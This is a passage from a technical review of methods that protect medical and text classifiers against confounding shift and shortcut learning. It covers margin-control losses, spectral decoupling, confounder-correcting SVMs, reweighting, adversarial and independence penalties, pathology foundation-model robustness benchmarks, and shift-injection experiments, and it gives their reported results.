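| Damped | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Stitched | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
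| Squared penalty | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

Every margin-control loss beat ordinary training on every dataset, by 5 to 10 percentage points with the confounder records and by 5 to 19 without them. With the records, the two-stage methods, JTT and CNC, both did about as well as margin control on CivilComments, but only CNC did on CelebA. Without the records, JTT did worse than ordinary training on CelebA and CivilComments, as did CNC on Waterbirds. A pass through the CivilComments data took about 60 minutes with margin control, 120 with JTT and 360 with CNC.

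Each figure averages only two runs from different random starting points. The standard deviation for ordinary training on CelebA, tuned with the records, was 9.4 points, which is about the size of the gain. The differences among the four losses are mostly too small to interpret, and no loss was best on all three datasets. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than any single comparison.

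Margin control also had more settings to choose from. On the photographs, Puli and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small). The margin-control losses add their own settings, so a full search would cover 24 combinations for the damped loss and 96 for each penalty. Picking the best of 96 gives an advantage over picking the best of eight, especially when the criterion is worst-group accuracy.

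Another check on CelebA suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Ordinary training exceeded 60% with only two of the eight combinations, while each margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight, once its own settings had been tuned with the confounder records.

The best ordinary classifier on CelebA also looked somewhat like one trained with margin control. Puli and colleagues trained it with a high learning rate and stopped at the 13th pass, when the loss was about 0.4 both for examples that followed the shortcut and for exceptions. They think a high learning rate and strong weight decay make training too unstable to maximise margins. If so, careful tuning can provide part of the benefit without a new loss, but finding the right settings requires confounder records. When they tuned without those records, ordinary training fell to 57.5%.

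### Wrong labels and uncertain labels

Hair colour should determine the label in CelebA, yet no method came near 100% accuracy. To find out why, Puli and colleagues drew a sample in which all four combinations of hair colour and gender were equally common, so that gender was no longer a shortcut. A classifier trained on this sample with the damped loss had a worst-group accuracy of 89%. Many of its apparent errors were photographs of blond people labelled as not blond. Margin control had improved on ordinary training despite these labelling errors, so it can help even when the stable feature does not predict the label perfectly.

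The argument for equal margins fails when some labels are wrong. A classifier that relies on hair colour alone gives a correctly labelled photograph a margin of b and a mislabelled one a margin of −b. It can equalise these margins only by memorising the mistakes or by using other features. Gender does not help to predict the mistakes if they are equally common among men and women. But if annotators overlook blond hair more often in men, gender helps to predict the recorded label, so training can lead the classifier to use it. Mount Sinai's more liberal labelling of pneumonia creates the same problem.

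Margin control cannot be expected to remove a confounder that adds information about the label. Each of the four losses is lower at any positive margin s than at −s. If label +1 has a probability above one half for some input, a score of s has a lower expected loss than a score of −s because it is right more often. The best score under margin control therefore has the same sign as the best score under log-loss. Networks trained with either method predict the same labels if there is enough data, the settings are the same for both classes, and the network is flexible enough to give each input its best score.

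The penalty changes little in the pneumonia example. A patient with a certain shadow on the X-ray had an 84% probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and an 11% probability at NIH. Ordinary training pushes the scores toward about 1.6 and −2.1. With the squared penalty and λ = 0.1, the best scores are about 0.8 and −0.9. Both are closer to zero, but the classifier still diagnoses pneumonia in the first patient and not in the second, based only on the hospital.

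The penalty also distorts the predicted probabilities. The logistic function converts the new scores to about 0.7 and 0.3, so a hospital would have to recalibrate them before reporting risks to patients.

So margin control can help only where ordinary training falls short of its own target, for instance because it memorises exceptions. Even there it can fail, as it did in Lim and colleagues' clusters, where a strong penalty on scores left the shortcut in place.

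### Spectral decoupling on medical images

Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues tested the squared penalty on prostate tissue and chest X-rays, comparing it in both cases with networks trained with ordinary weight decay (*Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, 2022).

They first added a shortcut to a set of 200,000 images of prostate tissue, half of them cancerous. They cut 16 small squares out of 25% of the benign images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones, so an image with cutouts was benign 91% of the time. In the test data, all the cancerous images had cutouts and none of the benign ones did.

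| Training | Accuracy | Share of cancerous images detected |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.752 | 0.523 |
| Spectral decoupling | 0.837 | 0.715 |
| Weight decay, with cutouts on all training images | 0.875 | 0.832 |

Spectral decoupling recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, but only in a version with four settings. The simple penalty with one setting made no difference. Pohjonen and colleagues tuned the four settings on the test data, and they present the result only as a demonstration that the penalty can influence which features a network learns. Small changes to the chosen values reduced accuracy considerably, and someone who does not know in advance how the association will change could not tune them this way. Maps of the image regions that influenced the networks showed no clear difference between the two methods, so such maps would not have revealed which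 network relied on the cutouts.

The results on unaltered tissue images were better. Pohjonen and colleagues trained networks to detect cancer on slides from Helsinki University Hospital, this time using the simple penalty, tuned on validation data. They tested the networks on four datasets that were progressively less similar to the training data. The penalty's gain in accuracy over weight decay rose from 0.35 percentage points on the most similar dataset to 1.0, 3.6 and 9.5 on the others, the last being slides from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands.

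Much of the improvement at Radboud seems to come from tolerance of different staining. Pathologists colour tissue with two dyes, and the strength of the colours varies between laboratories. When Pohjonen and colleagues adjusted the colours of the Radboud slides to match those from Helsinki, the accuracy of the networks trained with weight decay rose by 7.5 points, but spectral decoupling still did better. In simulations, spectral decoupling also helped with blurred images, by 12.4 points when the blur was severe, and with a weaker pink dye (eosin), but not with a weaker purple dye (haematoxylin).

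This evidence concerns transfer to an unseen site, not confounding shift. All the training slides came from one hospital, so the networks could not have learned that cancer was more common at one hospital than at another. A penalty that makes a network less sensitive to colour is useful, but it may not help when the mix of patients from each hospital changes.

The COVID-19 experiment comes closer to confounding shift. Pohjonen and colleagues trained networks on BIMCV, a Spanish collection of 9,171 X-rays in which positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals. They trained other networks on BIMCV plus 114,227 negative X-rays from a single hospital in Valencia, which made the source a strong clue to the diagnosis. They tested all the networks on a separate international collection.

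| Training data | Weight decay, AUC | Spectral decoupling, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospitals for both labels | 0.778 | 0.812 |
| With the negative X-rays from Valencia added | 0.711 | 0.747 |

Two sentences in the article, one for each training set, swap these figures between the methods, but the article's statistical tests and conclusions favor spectral decoupling.

Training on more than ten times as much data made both kinds of network worse. The AUC fell by 0.067 with weight decay and by 0.065 with spectral decoupling, so spectral decoupling gave practically no protection against the new shortcut. Pohjonen and colleagues attribute its constant lead over weight decay to greater tolerance of different images. They suspect that the source of the images was too easy to recognise, and they advise removing obvious associations from the training data before relying on the penalty. The absolute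 AUCs deserve caution because the test collection was a version of COVIDx, in which later work found shortcuts.

A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that compare margin control with backdoor adjustment on the same data. Combining the two methods would take some care, because backdoor adjustment averages probabilities, which margin control distorts.

### Support vector machines that penalise a recorded confounder

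An older family of methods starts from the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained explicitly for large margins. Its objective combines a penalty on the squared weights with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which is zero for any margin m of at least 1. The hinge loss doesn't reward raising a margin above 1, but it doesn't penalise larger margins, so margins can remain unequal. If every training example must have a margin of at least 1, the SVM finds the same max-margin solution that gradient descent approaches, so it also favours the shortcut.

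The confounder-correcting SVM (ccSVM), introduced in 2011, adds a penalty on the statistical dependence between the classifier and a recorded confounder. A common measure of dependence is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which *Domain Independent SVM for Transfer Learning in Brain Decoding* (2019) uses in a related classifier. Its formula is

HSIC = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

Here K is a table of how similar each pair of the n examples is in one respect, such as the classifier's score, and L is the same table for another, such as the patient's age. H subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting table. HSIC is large if examples with similar scores also tend to have similar ages. With suitable measures of similarity, it approaches zero as n grows only if score and age are independent.

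The simplest measure of similarity is the product of two values. HSIC is then the squared covariance between the score f and the confounder z, which detects only linear dependence. A basic linear objective of this kind is

minimise ½‖w‖² + C·Σ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + λ·cov(f, z)²

where C sets the cost of small margins and λ the strength of the correction. Let c be the list of each feature's covariance with the confounder. The covariance between score and confounder is then w·c, so the extra term makes weights expensive only in the direction c. The result is the same as shrinking the inputs in that direction by a factor of √(1 + 2λ‖c‖²) and then fitting an ordinary SVM. The developers of ccSVM proved a similar equivalence for their method, which is convenient because standard SVM software can then do the fitting.

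In experiments on clinical data, correcting for confounders improved the diagnosis of tumours using samples from different laboratories, and of tuberculosis in patients who varied in age, ethnicity and gender. Later work applied the correction to another kernel method, intended for data with many more measurements than patients.

Like backdoor adjustment, ccSVM needs the confounder for the training examples. Unlike margin control, it also has the weakness of penalizing any dependence between score and confounder, including the dependence a correct classifier would have. In the linear task, the shortcut variable z matches the label in 90% of the examples, so even a classifier that always outputs the true label has a covariance of 0.8 with z. To bring the covariance to zero, the classifier must use the shortcut in reverse, with B·w_z = −0.8·w_y. The margins become 0.2·w_y where shortcut and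 label agree and 1.8·w_y where they disagree.

Every example is still classified correctly, since the stable feature predicts the label perfectly. But a patient with ambiguous signs could be misclassified, because a strong penalty would make the classifier treat attendance at the high-rate hospital as evidence against the disease. Balancing the training data first, so that label and confounder are unrelated, avoids this overcorrection.

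## Balancing, weighting and independence penalties, and their tests on medical images

If every hospital in the training data has the same rate of disease, recognising the hospital does not help a classifier predict the disease. One can therefore address a confounder by removing its association with the label before training. This works with any classifier and loss function but, like backdoor adjustment, requires a record of the confounder for each training example.

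### Subsampling and weighting

In the earlier example, half of the notes at site A and a fifth of those at site B are positive. If each site supplies 1,000 notes, the smallest of the four combinations of site and label is the 200 positive notes from site B. Subsampling randomly discards notes from the other three groups until all four are the same size, which leaves 800 of the 2,000 notes. Oversampling keeps all the notes and repeats some from the smaller groups. Both methods raise the overall share of positive notes from 35% to 50%, so the classifier's probabilities will be too high until one corrects them with Bayes' rule.

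Weighting uses every note once and multiplies its loss by

w = P(y)·P(z) / P(y,z) = P(y) / P(y|z)

Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, derive this weight from the average loss in a population where label and confounder are unrelated. They assume that inputs with a given label and confounder value have the same distribution in that population as in the training data. The two populations then differ only in how common each combination of label and confounder value is, and the weight corrects for this difference.

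| Group | Notes | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, positive | 500 | 0.35/0.5 = 0.7 | 350 |
| Site A, negative | 500 | 0.65/0.5 = 1.3 | 650 |
| Site B, positive | 200 | 0.35/0.2 = 1.75 | 350 |
| Site B, negative | 800 | 0.65/0.8 ≈ 0.81 | 650 |

After weighting, 35% of the notes are positive at both sites. A note containing the term that multiplies the odds of drug abuse by 4 should now score 0.68, whichever site it seems to come from. Backdoor adjustment gave it 0.65.

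Unequal weights make the estimates noisier. By a standard approximation, the 2,000 weighted notes are worth about 1,800 equally weighted ones, far more than the 800 left by subsampling. A stronger association makes the noise worse. If only 1% of site B's notes were positive, each of those 10 notes would get a weight of 25.5, and a few unusual notes could distort the classifier. Weighting can't make up for a group with no examples, as in the early COVID-19 data.

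Weighting can also have no effect. Linn, Gaonkar and colleagues (2015) point out in *Addressing Confounding in Predictive Models with an Application to Neuroimaging* that this happens to a support vector machine when a linear boundary separates the training labels perfectly. Giving an example a weight of 3 is like including three copies of it. If the boundary already has to classify that example correctly, the extra copies add no new condition.

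Something similar happens with log-loss. For a large margin m, the loss is about e^(−m), so multiplying it by 1.75 has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln 1.75, or 0.56. This matters when margins are around 1 but hardly at all once they have grown to 20. A large network that fits all its training examples can therefore learn almost the same classifier with weights as without them. Subsampling avoids this problem because it changes which examples the classifier has to fit.

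### Regressing the confounder out of the features

Rao and colleagues describe a different approach as standard in brain imaging. For each feature x, such as the amount of grey matter at one point in the brain, one fits a linear regression on the confounder and keeps only what the regression does not explain:

x_adjusted = x − (β₀ + β₁z)

Regression adjusts the features for the confounder, and the classifier then trains on the adjusted features. Unlike weighting, which removes the association between label and confounder without changing the inputs, regression leaves that association in place. Regression can therefore overcorrect, because it attributes any difference between the sites to the confounder, including the difference due to disease.

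Suppose a feature is 1 in patients and 0 in healthy people, and the site does not affect it. If the disease rate is 50% at site A and 20% at site B, the feature averages 0.5 at site A and 0.2 at site B, and the regression subtracts these averages. A patient's value becomes 0.5 at site A but 0.8 at site B. An ambiguous value of 0.4 becomes −0.1 at site A and 0.2 at site B, so the same scan looks more like disease at the site where disease is rarer.

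Fitting the regression to healthy people only avoids this. In the example, their average is 0 at both sites, so nothing is subtracted. But this version assumes that the confounder affects patients and healthy people in the same way. When Linn and colleagues simulated a feature that age changed differently in the two groups, the feature was still related to age after this correction. Both versions also remove only differences in averages. If one scanner produces noisier images than another, a flexible classifier can still tell the scanners apart by the noise.

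### Making the score independent of the confounder

Another family of methods uses the training objective to make a classifier insensitive to the confounder. Ideally, the classifier would be counterfactually invariant. Let X(z) be the input a patient would have produced at hospital z, with everything else about the patient unchanged. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any two hospitals z and z′.

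Tan and colleagues prove that such a classifier has the same average loss however P(Y|Z) changes, provided the label rate P(Y) stays fixed. The result holds for tasks where the label affects the input, as when a disease changes a scan. If the input determines the label instead, the result requires two more conditions. First, the confounder and the part of the input it does not affect must together contain all the information about the label that is in the input. Second, changing only the confounder must not change the label. This second condition would fail if one hospital's radiologists used a looser definition of pneumonia.

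Nobody can usually observe the same patient at two hospitals, so researchers aim for a consequence of invariance that they can check:

f(X) is independent of Z given Y

Patients with the disease must have the same distribution of scores at every hospital, and so must people without it. This protects against confounding shift. In the formulas for Bender and colleagues' scanners, sensitivity and specificity depended on the association φ only because the detection rates differed between scanners, so φ drops out if TPR₁ = TPR₂ and TNR₁ = TNR₂. A useless classifier that gives every patient the same score also satisfies the condition, so it must be combined with a loss that rewards correct predictions.

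Conditioning on Y matters because when disease rates differ between hospitals, even a perfect classifier's scores depend on the hospital. This is why the confounder-correcting SVM could overcorrect. A perfect classifier still satisfies the conditional rule, and after balancing it also satisfies the unconditional rule.

Adversarial training uses a second output that predicts the confounder, as Brown and colleagues' shortcut test did when it erased age from a network's features. This output learns to predict the confounder as well as it can, while the layers that compute the features learn to minimise

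L_label − λ·L_confounder

where the two terms are the prediction losses and λ sets the trade-off. The minus sign means that training favours features from which the second output cannot recover the confounder. In the simplest version, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), the penalty is unconditional, so with a strong association it can erase signs of the disease along with signs of the hospital. A conditional version (CDANN) removes only the information about the confounder that remains once the label is known.

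Distribution matching measures directly how different the features are at two sites. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With k as a measure of similarity, a and a′ as the features of two examples from one site, and b and b′ as those of two from the other, its square is

average k(a,a′) + average k(b,b′) − 2 · average k(a,b)

This is zero if examples are on average as similar across sites as within them. With a suitable k, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. To target the conditional rule, one computes the quantity separately for positive and negative examples and adds both values to the loss. CORAL, a simpler related method, matches only the features' variances and correlations.

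### Brain scans, 2015 to 2023

Confounders are a familiar problem in brain imaging. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* gives the example of head movement in the scanner, which varies with age and changes the recorded signal. A classifier that seems to detect brain ageing may instead be detecting how much people move.

Linn and colleagues tested weighting with support vector machines. In simulations with 100 features and 300 examples, the weighted version came closest to the classifier they would have obtained without confounding and had the highest median accuracy on unconfounded test data. But it produced more outliers than regression did, because some runs had very large weights by chance.

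Linn and colleagues then used brain scans of 551 people aged 69 to 90, 327 with mild cognitive impairment and 224 healthy, from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large American study. Each extra year of age was associated with about 6% higher odds of being in the impaired group. The classifiers used the volumes of 137 brain regions. As a reference, they trained a classifier on a subset in which patients and healthy people had matching ages, then measured how far each method's coefficients were from the reference coefficients. The distance was 0.76 with no correction, 0.56 with regression, 0.58 with regression fitted to healthy people and 0.52 with weighting. All the corrections brought the coefficients closer to the reference, with small differences between them. The test did not measure how well the classifiers diagnosed new patients.

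Rao and colleagues did measure predictions, but of numbers rather than categories. They first predicted scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test for dementia, from ADNI scans with 157,026 features each. They selected 400 people among whom sex and score were unrelated. They drew training samples of 100 people from one half, in which men tended to have higher scores, and tested on all 200 people in the other half. In the second task, they predicted the age of 272 healthy people from scans with 210,539 features each. The confounder was which of two London hospitals made the scan, and each training sample had 80 people. Each task had eight confounded training samples. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better.

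| Method | Dementia score, confounded by sex | Age, confounded by hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the confounder | 8.02 | 30.08 |
| Regressing it out of the features | 7.94 | 31.66 |
| Adding it as an input | 8.43 | 31.54 |
| Weighting | 8.02 | 29.91 |

No method was clearly better than ignoring the confounder on both tasks. There was room for improvement, because all four had lower errors when Rao and colleagues trained them on unconfounded samples of the same size.

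Weighting seems to have failed because there were over a thousand times as many features as people, which Rao and colleagues suspect reduced the weights' effect. In 9 of the 16 training samples, weighting gave exactly the same predictions as no weighting, even though it had made the samples more balanced. This could happen because the weights in their prediction formula affect only a term for random noise. If the model fits the training data so closely that it estimates almost no noise, the weights have almost no effect. Linn and colleagues had warned of the equivalent problem for classifiers, but their own test had fewer features than people.

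Regression failed for a different reason. Rao and colleagues found that it shifted the errors in the opposite direction to the bias in the training data, as expected from the overcorrection in the two-site example. In the age task, it also almost tripled the gap between the errors at the two hospitals, from 5.5 to 16.0. They add that a linear regression may be the wrong model of how a scanner affects an image.

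Adding the confounder as an input did worse than ignoring it on both tasks. Rao and colleagues gave the model each test person's true sex or hospital, so the model could apply the outdated association directly. Backdoor adjustment instead averages over the confounder's possible values.

These results show that nominally balancing the training data may leave the predictions unchanged. They cover only two small regression tasks with linear models, and they do not show that correction is useless.

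Adversarial training suits neural networks, which can learn their own features from the scan. In *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI*, Leming, Das and Im (2023) trained networks on 17,076 routine brain scans from Massachusetts General Hospital to detect Alzheimer's disease. They tried to remove 11 confounders at once, including age, sex, marital status and several scanner settings. In one step, the later layers learned to predict the disease and the true confounders from the features. In the next, the earlier layers learned to produce features that made those later layers output the correct diagnosis but the same fixed value of each confounder for everyone. Afterwards, the AUC for predicting each confounder was within about 0.1 of chance.

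Removing the confounders improved the diagnosis only when Leming and colleagues excluded uncertain cases. Without this exclusion, on 3,948 scans from people aged 55 and over, with patients and others matched by age, both the adversarial and the ordinary networks were right 57.9% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. To exclude uncertain cases, the researchers trained ten networks of each kind and kept the scans on which the average prediction was at least 90% confident. Accuracy was then 79.2% with adversarial training and 68.4% without it.

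The second comparison is hard to interpret because the adversarial networks kept 706 scans and the ordinary ones kept 1,238. Part of the gain could come from classifying fewer and easier scans. Comparing the methods on the same number of scans would have been fairer.

### The 2026 disentanglement benchmark

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, by Sarah Müller and Philipp Berens, compares balancing with several independence penalties on the same data. There are three tasks:

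- telling the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with the thickness of the strokes as the confounder
- detecting pleural effusion on CheXpert chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confounder
- detecting drusen (deposits under the retina) on retinal scans, with an artificial image filter as the confounder

They chose the training images so that label and confounder matched in 95% of them, while each label and each confounder value appeared in about half. They tested on the original test data, on balanced data, and on data where label and confounder differed in 95% of images.

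Each network reduced an image to four numbers, two for predicting the label and two for predicting the confounder. The three penalties, distance correlation, mutual information and MMD, were meant to make the two pairs independent. Distance correlation measures whether examples that are far apart in one pair also tend to be far apart in the other. Mutual information is a general measure of how much can be learned about one pair from the other, and a method called MINE trains another neural network to estimate it. The adversarial network used one shared set of numbers instead of two pairs. Müller and Berens also combined each method with balancing by oversampling.

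The table gives AUC, averaged over five training runs on different parts of the data. The fourth column shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the features meant for the diagnosis; 50% is ideal.

| Method | X-rays, original test | X-rays, reversed | Retinal scans, reversed | Sex recognised from X-ray features | Minutes to train on X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
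| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
| Balancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversarial + balancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation + balancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |
| MINE + balancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% | 23 |
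| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 |
| MMD + balancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% | 1 |

On the X-rays, ordinary training fell below chance when the association was reversed. Balancing alone achieved almost all of the improvement that any method did, and took less time than ordinary training. No penalty improved on balancing by more than 0.01, which is less than the standard deviation between runs (0.03 to 0.05). On the retinal scans, balancing gave about two-thirds of the best improvement, and adding the distance correlation penalty gave the rest. Results on the digits were similar, but the differences were smaller. When the association was reversed, the AUC was 0.88 for ordinary training, 0.97 for balancing and 0.98 for balancing with distance correlation.

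Distance correlation probably needed balancing because its penalty is unconditional. When effusion and sex have a 95% association, a pair of numbers that perfectly represents effusion is strongly dependent on a pair that perfectly represents sex, so the penalty discourages the correct solution. Balancing removes this conflict. This doesn't explain why MINE did well without balancing, but MINE was by far the slowest method, taking 501 minutes on the digits compared with one minute for balancing.

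The way Müller and Berens used MMD explains its poor results more simply than their suggestion that the measure is sensitive to how the features are distributed. They used it to measure the discrepancy between the distributions of two pairs of numbers. This discrepancy is zero if the pairs are identical copies, which are as dependent as they can be, so this use of MMD does not penalise dependence. The result is therefore weak evidence about the usual version, which compares the features of different sites.

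The fourth column again shows that a network can encode a confounder without relying on it. After balancing, the patient's sex could still be predicted correctly from the numbers for the diagnosis 67% of the time, and stroke thickness from those for the digits 84% of the time, yet both networks did well after the reversal. A hospital concerned only with this one shift would gain little from the cleaner separation on the X-rays, though Müller and Berens consider it an advantage in itself.

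The benefits also depended on how strong the association was in training. On the digits, no method gained much over ordinary training until the association exceeded 85%, and at 98% the best gained 25 to 30 percentage points of AUC. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. Adversarial training without balancing got worse above 90%, perhaps because it was erasing signs of effusion.

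All these tests involve a single recorded confounder with two values and at least some examples of every combination of confounder value and label. In experiments on text, Tan and colleagues also found that removing the association between confounder and label from the training data is a strong baseline.

### Pathology models and the medical centre

Classifiers for tissue slides now usually start from a foundation model, a large network trained on many unlabelled images. The model turns each tile, a small square of a slide, into an embedding, and a simple classifier learns to predict the diagnosis from these embeddings. Laboratories stain, cut and scan tissue differently, so the medical centre is an obvious confounder.

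De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models and found that all strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from. The centre was easier to predict from the embeddings than the cancer type was. When a classifier got the cancer type wrong, this was typically because the image resembled images of other cancers from the same centre.

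They also introduced the Robustness Index. For each tile, they find the k tiles with the most similar embeddings and count those with the same tissue type from another centre (SO) and those with another tissue type from the same centre (OS). The index is total SO divided by the total of SO and OS. It is 1 if only the biology matters among these neighbours and 0 if only the centre does. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes PathoROB, a public benchmark built around this index, which has three datasets with 28 tissue and cancer types from 34 centres.

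Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, applied PathoROB to 20 models and found a flaw in the index. A tile contributes to the index only if its closest 11 neighbours include at least one of the two kinds that the index counts. On the largest dataset, 20,400 tiles of lymph nodes from two centres, only 10% to 46% of tiles contributed, depending on the model, so different models' scores were based on different tiles.

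Their alternative, CRoMa, looks as far as necessary to find the five nearest neighbours of each kind. With d as the average distance to them, each tile's value is

(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

This measure is positive if the same tissue from another centre is closer than different tissue from the same centre. On the lymph nodes, the median ranged from 0.20 for the best models to −0.44 for the worst. Every model had values of zero or below on at least 9% of tiles. Accuracy at recognising tumours did not reflect these differences. CONCH and Hibou-L both identified tumour tissue about 97% of the time, but their medians were 0.20 and −0.44 respectively.

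Grisi and colleagues trained logistic classifiers on the embeddings while raising the association between centre and label in steps, from none to complete. They measured the association with Cramér's V, which equals the absolute value of φ for two binary variables. They kept the number of training examples and the overall shares of each label and centre fixed, and repeated the procedure 20 times. They tested the classifiers on balanced data from the same centres and on data from other centres.

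The measure of harm is the average loss of accuracy over the whole range of V, as a share of the loss that would reduce the classifier to guessing. If accuracy falls from 95% to 79.2% on a task where guessing gives 50%, the loss is 15.8 of 45 points, or 35%.

They applied the same procedure to four models that produce one embedding for each whole slide. The task was to detect cancer in prostate biopsies from a Dutch and a Swedish centre, with 400 slides for training and validation. The external test used 324 biopsies from a Middle Eastern population.

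| Slide model | Average change, same two centres | Average change, external data |
|---|---|---|
| MOOZY | −6.5% | +4.8% |
| PRISM | −7.8% | −8.3% |
| TITAN | −18.9% | −12.6% |
| Prov-GigaPath | −24.5% | −10.7% |

These figures are averages over the whole range, so the loss at complete association can be considerably larger. If the loss grew steadily from zero, it would reach twice the average. Prov-GigaPath's external accuracy was only 54.8% before any confounding, so its result there is also less reassuring than it looks.

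Among the 20 tile models, those with a higher median CRoMa lost less. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 on the three datasets when the test data came from the training centres, and 0.64 to 0.85 when they came from other centres. This is consistent with the linear task that Puli and colleagues analysed, in which a penalty on large weights favours whichever signal is larger in the embedding when the shortcut always matches the label. The choice of foundation model therefore matters most when the association is so complete that balancing is impossible.

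Correcting the embeddings afterwards has worked poorly. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested ComBat, a widely used method related to confound regression, which estimates and removes each centre's effect on the average and spread of every feature. The study's joint measure of performance and robustness fell in 34 of 48 combinations of foundation model, dataset and method of combining tiles, and rose in the other 14. The average change was −0.63 percentage points.

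Changing the foundation model itself looks more promising. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trains existing models further to make their embeddings less sensitive to stain and scanner. The same tissue can be stained or scanned in more than one way, so pathologists can see roughly how an image would have looked with a different stain or scanner. Most clinical data lack this kind of counterfactual. Fine-tuning raised the Robustness Index of every model, by 0.048 to 0.366, with little loss in how well the embeddings separated tissue types. However, the index describes which embeddings are close together and doesn't measure accuracy after a confounding shift.

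## Experiments that inject a shift into text, clinical notes and speech

Researchers can test how well a method works under confounding shift by creating the shift themselves. They start from one dataset with a recorded confounder and choose which examples go into the training and test sets, without altering any labels. Because they control the size and direction of the shift, they can compare methods under anything from no shift to a complete reversal of the association between the confounder and the label.

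### The injection protocol

Landeiro and Culotta choose a label rate b for one value of the confounder, P(Y=1|Z=1), separately for the training and test data. They keep P(Y) and P(Z) the same in both, which determines the label rate at the other value:

P(Y=1|Z=0) = (P(Y=1) − b · P(Z=1)) / P(Z=0)

They then draw examples at random, without replacement, until each combination of label and confounder has the required number. The training and test examples for each combination come from the same pool, so any systematic loss of accuracy must come from the changed proportions and not from different patients or writers.

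They measure the shift by the correlation between label and confounder in the training data minus the same correlation in the test data. If the two labels are equally common, and so are the two confounder values, the correlation is 2b − 1. Training with b = 0.9 and testing with b = 0.1 gives 0.8 − (−0.8) = 1.6, the largest shift in their experiments.

Ding and colleagues instead use the ratio of the two label rates:

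α = P(Y=1|Z=1) / P(Y=1|Z=0)

The table shows both measures for the earlier example, in which the two sites supply the same number of notes and 35% of all notes are positive. Site B has Z = 1, and the training data have α = 0.4.

| α at test | Positive at site A | Positive at site B | Correlation of label with site B | Change from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64% | 6% | −0.60 | Association strengthens |
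| 0.4 | 50% | 20% | −0.31 | None |
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 0 | Association disappears |
| 2.5 | 20% | 50% | 0.31 | Association reverses |
| 10 | 6% | 64% | 0.60 | Association reverses and strengthens |

The same α can describe associations of different strength. Label rates of 10% and 4% also give α = 0.4, but the correlation is then only −0.12. Values of α are therefore comparable only between datasets with similar overall label rates.

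### Tweets, film reviews and Yelp reviews

In the Twitter task, Landeiro and Culotta predicted a user's city, with gender as the confounder. They collected geotagged tweets, inferred each user's gender from their first name, and kept 6,000 users, split evenly among the four combinations of city and gender. In this task and the film-review task, where the confounder was whether the film was a horror film, they varied b from 0.1 to 0.9 in both the training and test data and averaged the results of five random splits for each pair of values.

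They compared backdoor adjustment, with v = 1 and v = 10, with an ordinary logistic classifier, subsampling and two other methods:

- Matching pairs each example with one that has the same confounder value but the opposite label, and trains the classifier to tell the two apart.
- Summing out predicts label and confounder together, then adds up the probabilities over the confounder's values.

On the Twitter data, subsampling and backdoor adjustment with v = 10 were the most accurate methods under a large shift (a correlation difference of at least 0.6 in either direction). Both were about 20 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary classifier and matching, about 15 points more accurate than backdoor adjustment with v = 1, and up to 30 points more accurate than summing out. With no shift, the stronger adjustment (v = 10) lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

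Landeiro and Culotta attribute the poor results of summing out to how hard it is to learn the label and confounder together from limited data. But summing out would not have helped even with unlimited data, because adding up P(y,z|x) over z gives P(y|x), which is what ordinary training estimates. Backdoor adjustment differs from ordinary training only because it weights by P(z).

Subsampling did well under large shifts on Twitter, but both versions of backdoor adjustment were more accurate on average over all the training associations. Subsampling keeps only a fifth of the examples when b is 0.1 or 0.9 in training. It did worse on the film reviews, where it was about ten points less accurate than the other methods. About 18% of the films were horror, and only 5% of the positive reviews were of horror films, so balancing the four combinations left little to train on.

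The other methods differed much less on the film reviews than on Twitter. Horror films were too rare for the association to distort the classifier's predictions for most reviews, and correlation differences did not exceed 0.7. Backdoor adjustment was again the most robust method. With v = 10, it was significantly more accurate than the ordinary classifier at 19 of the 32 correlation differences across the two tasks and significantly less accurate at 8, mostly where the training and test data were similar.

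These results depend on knowing the confounder accurately. In another Twitter experiment, the association with gender was strong in training and weak at test. Backdoor adjustment raised F1 from 0.78 to 0.82, but it lost much of this advantage as Landeiro and Culotta gave more of the training users the wrong gender label. The original labels probably contained some errors too, because first names are an imperfect guide to gender.

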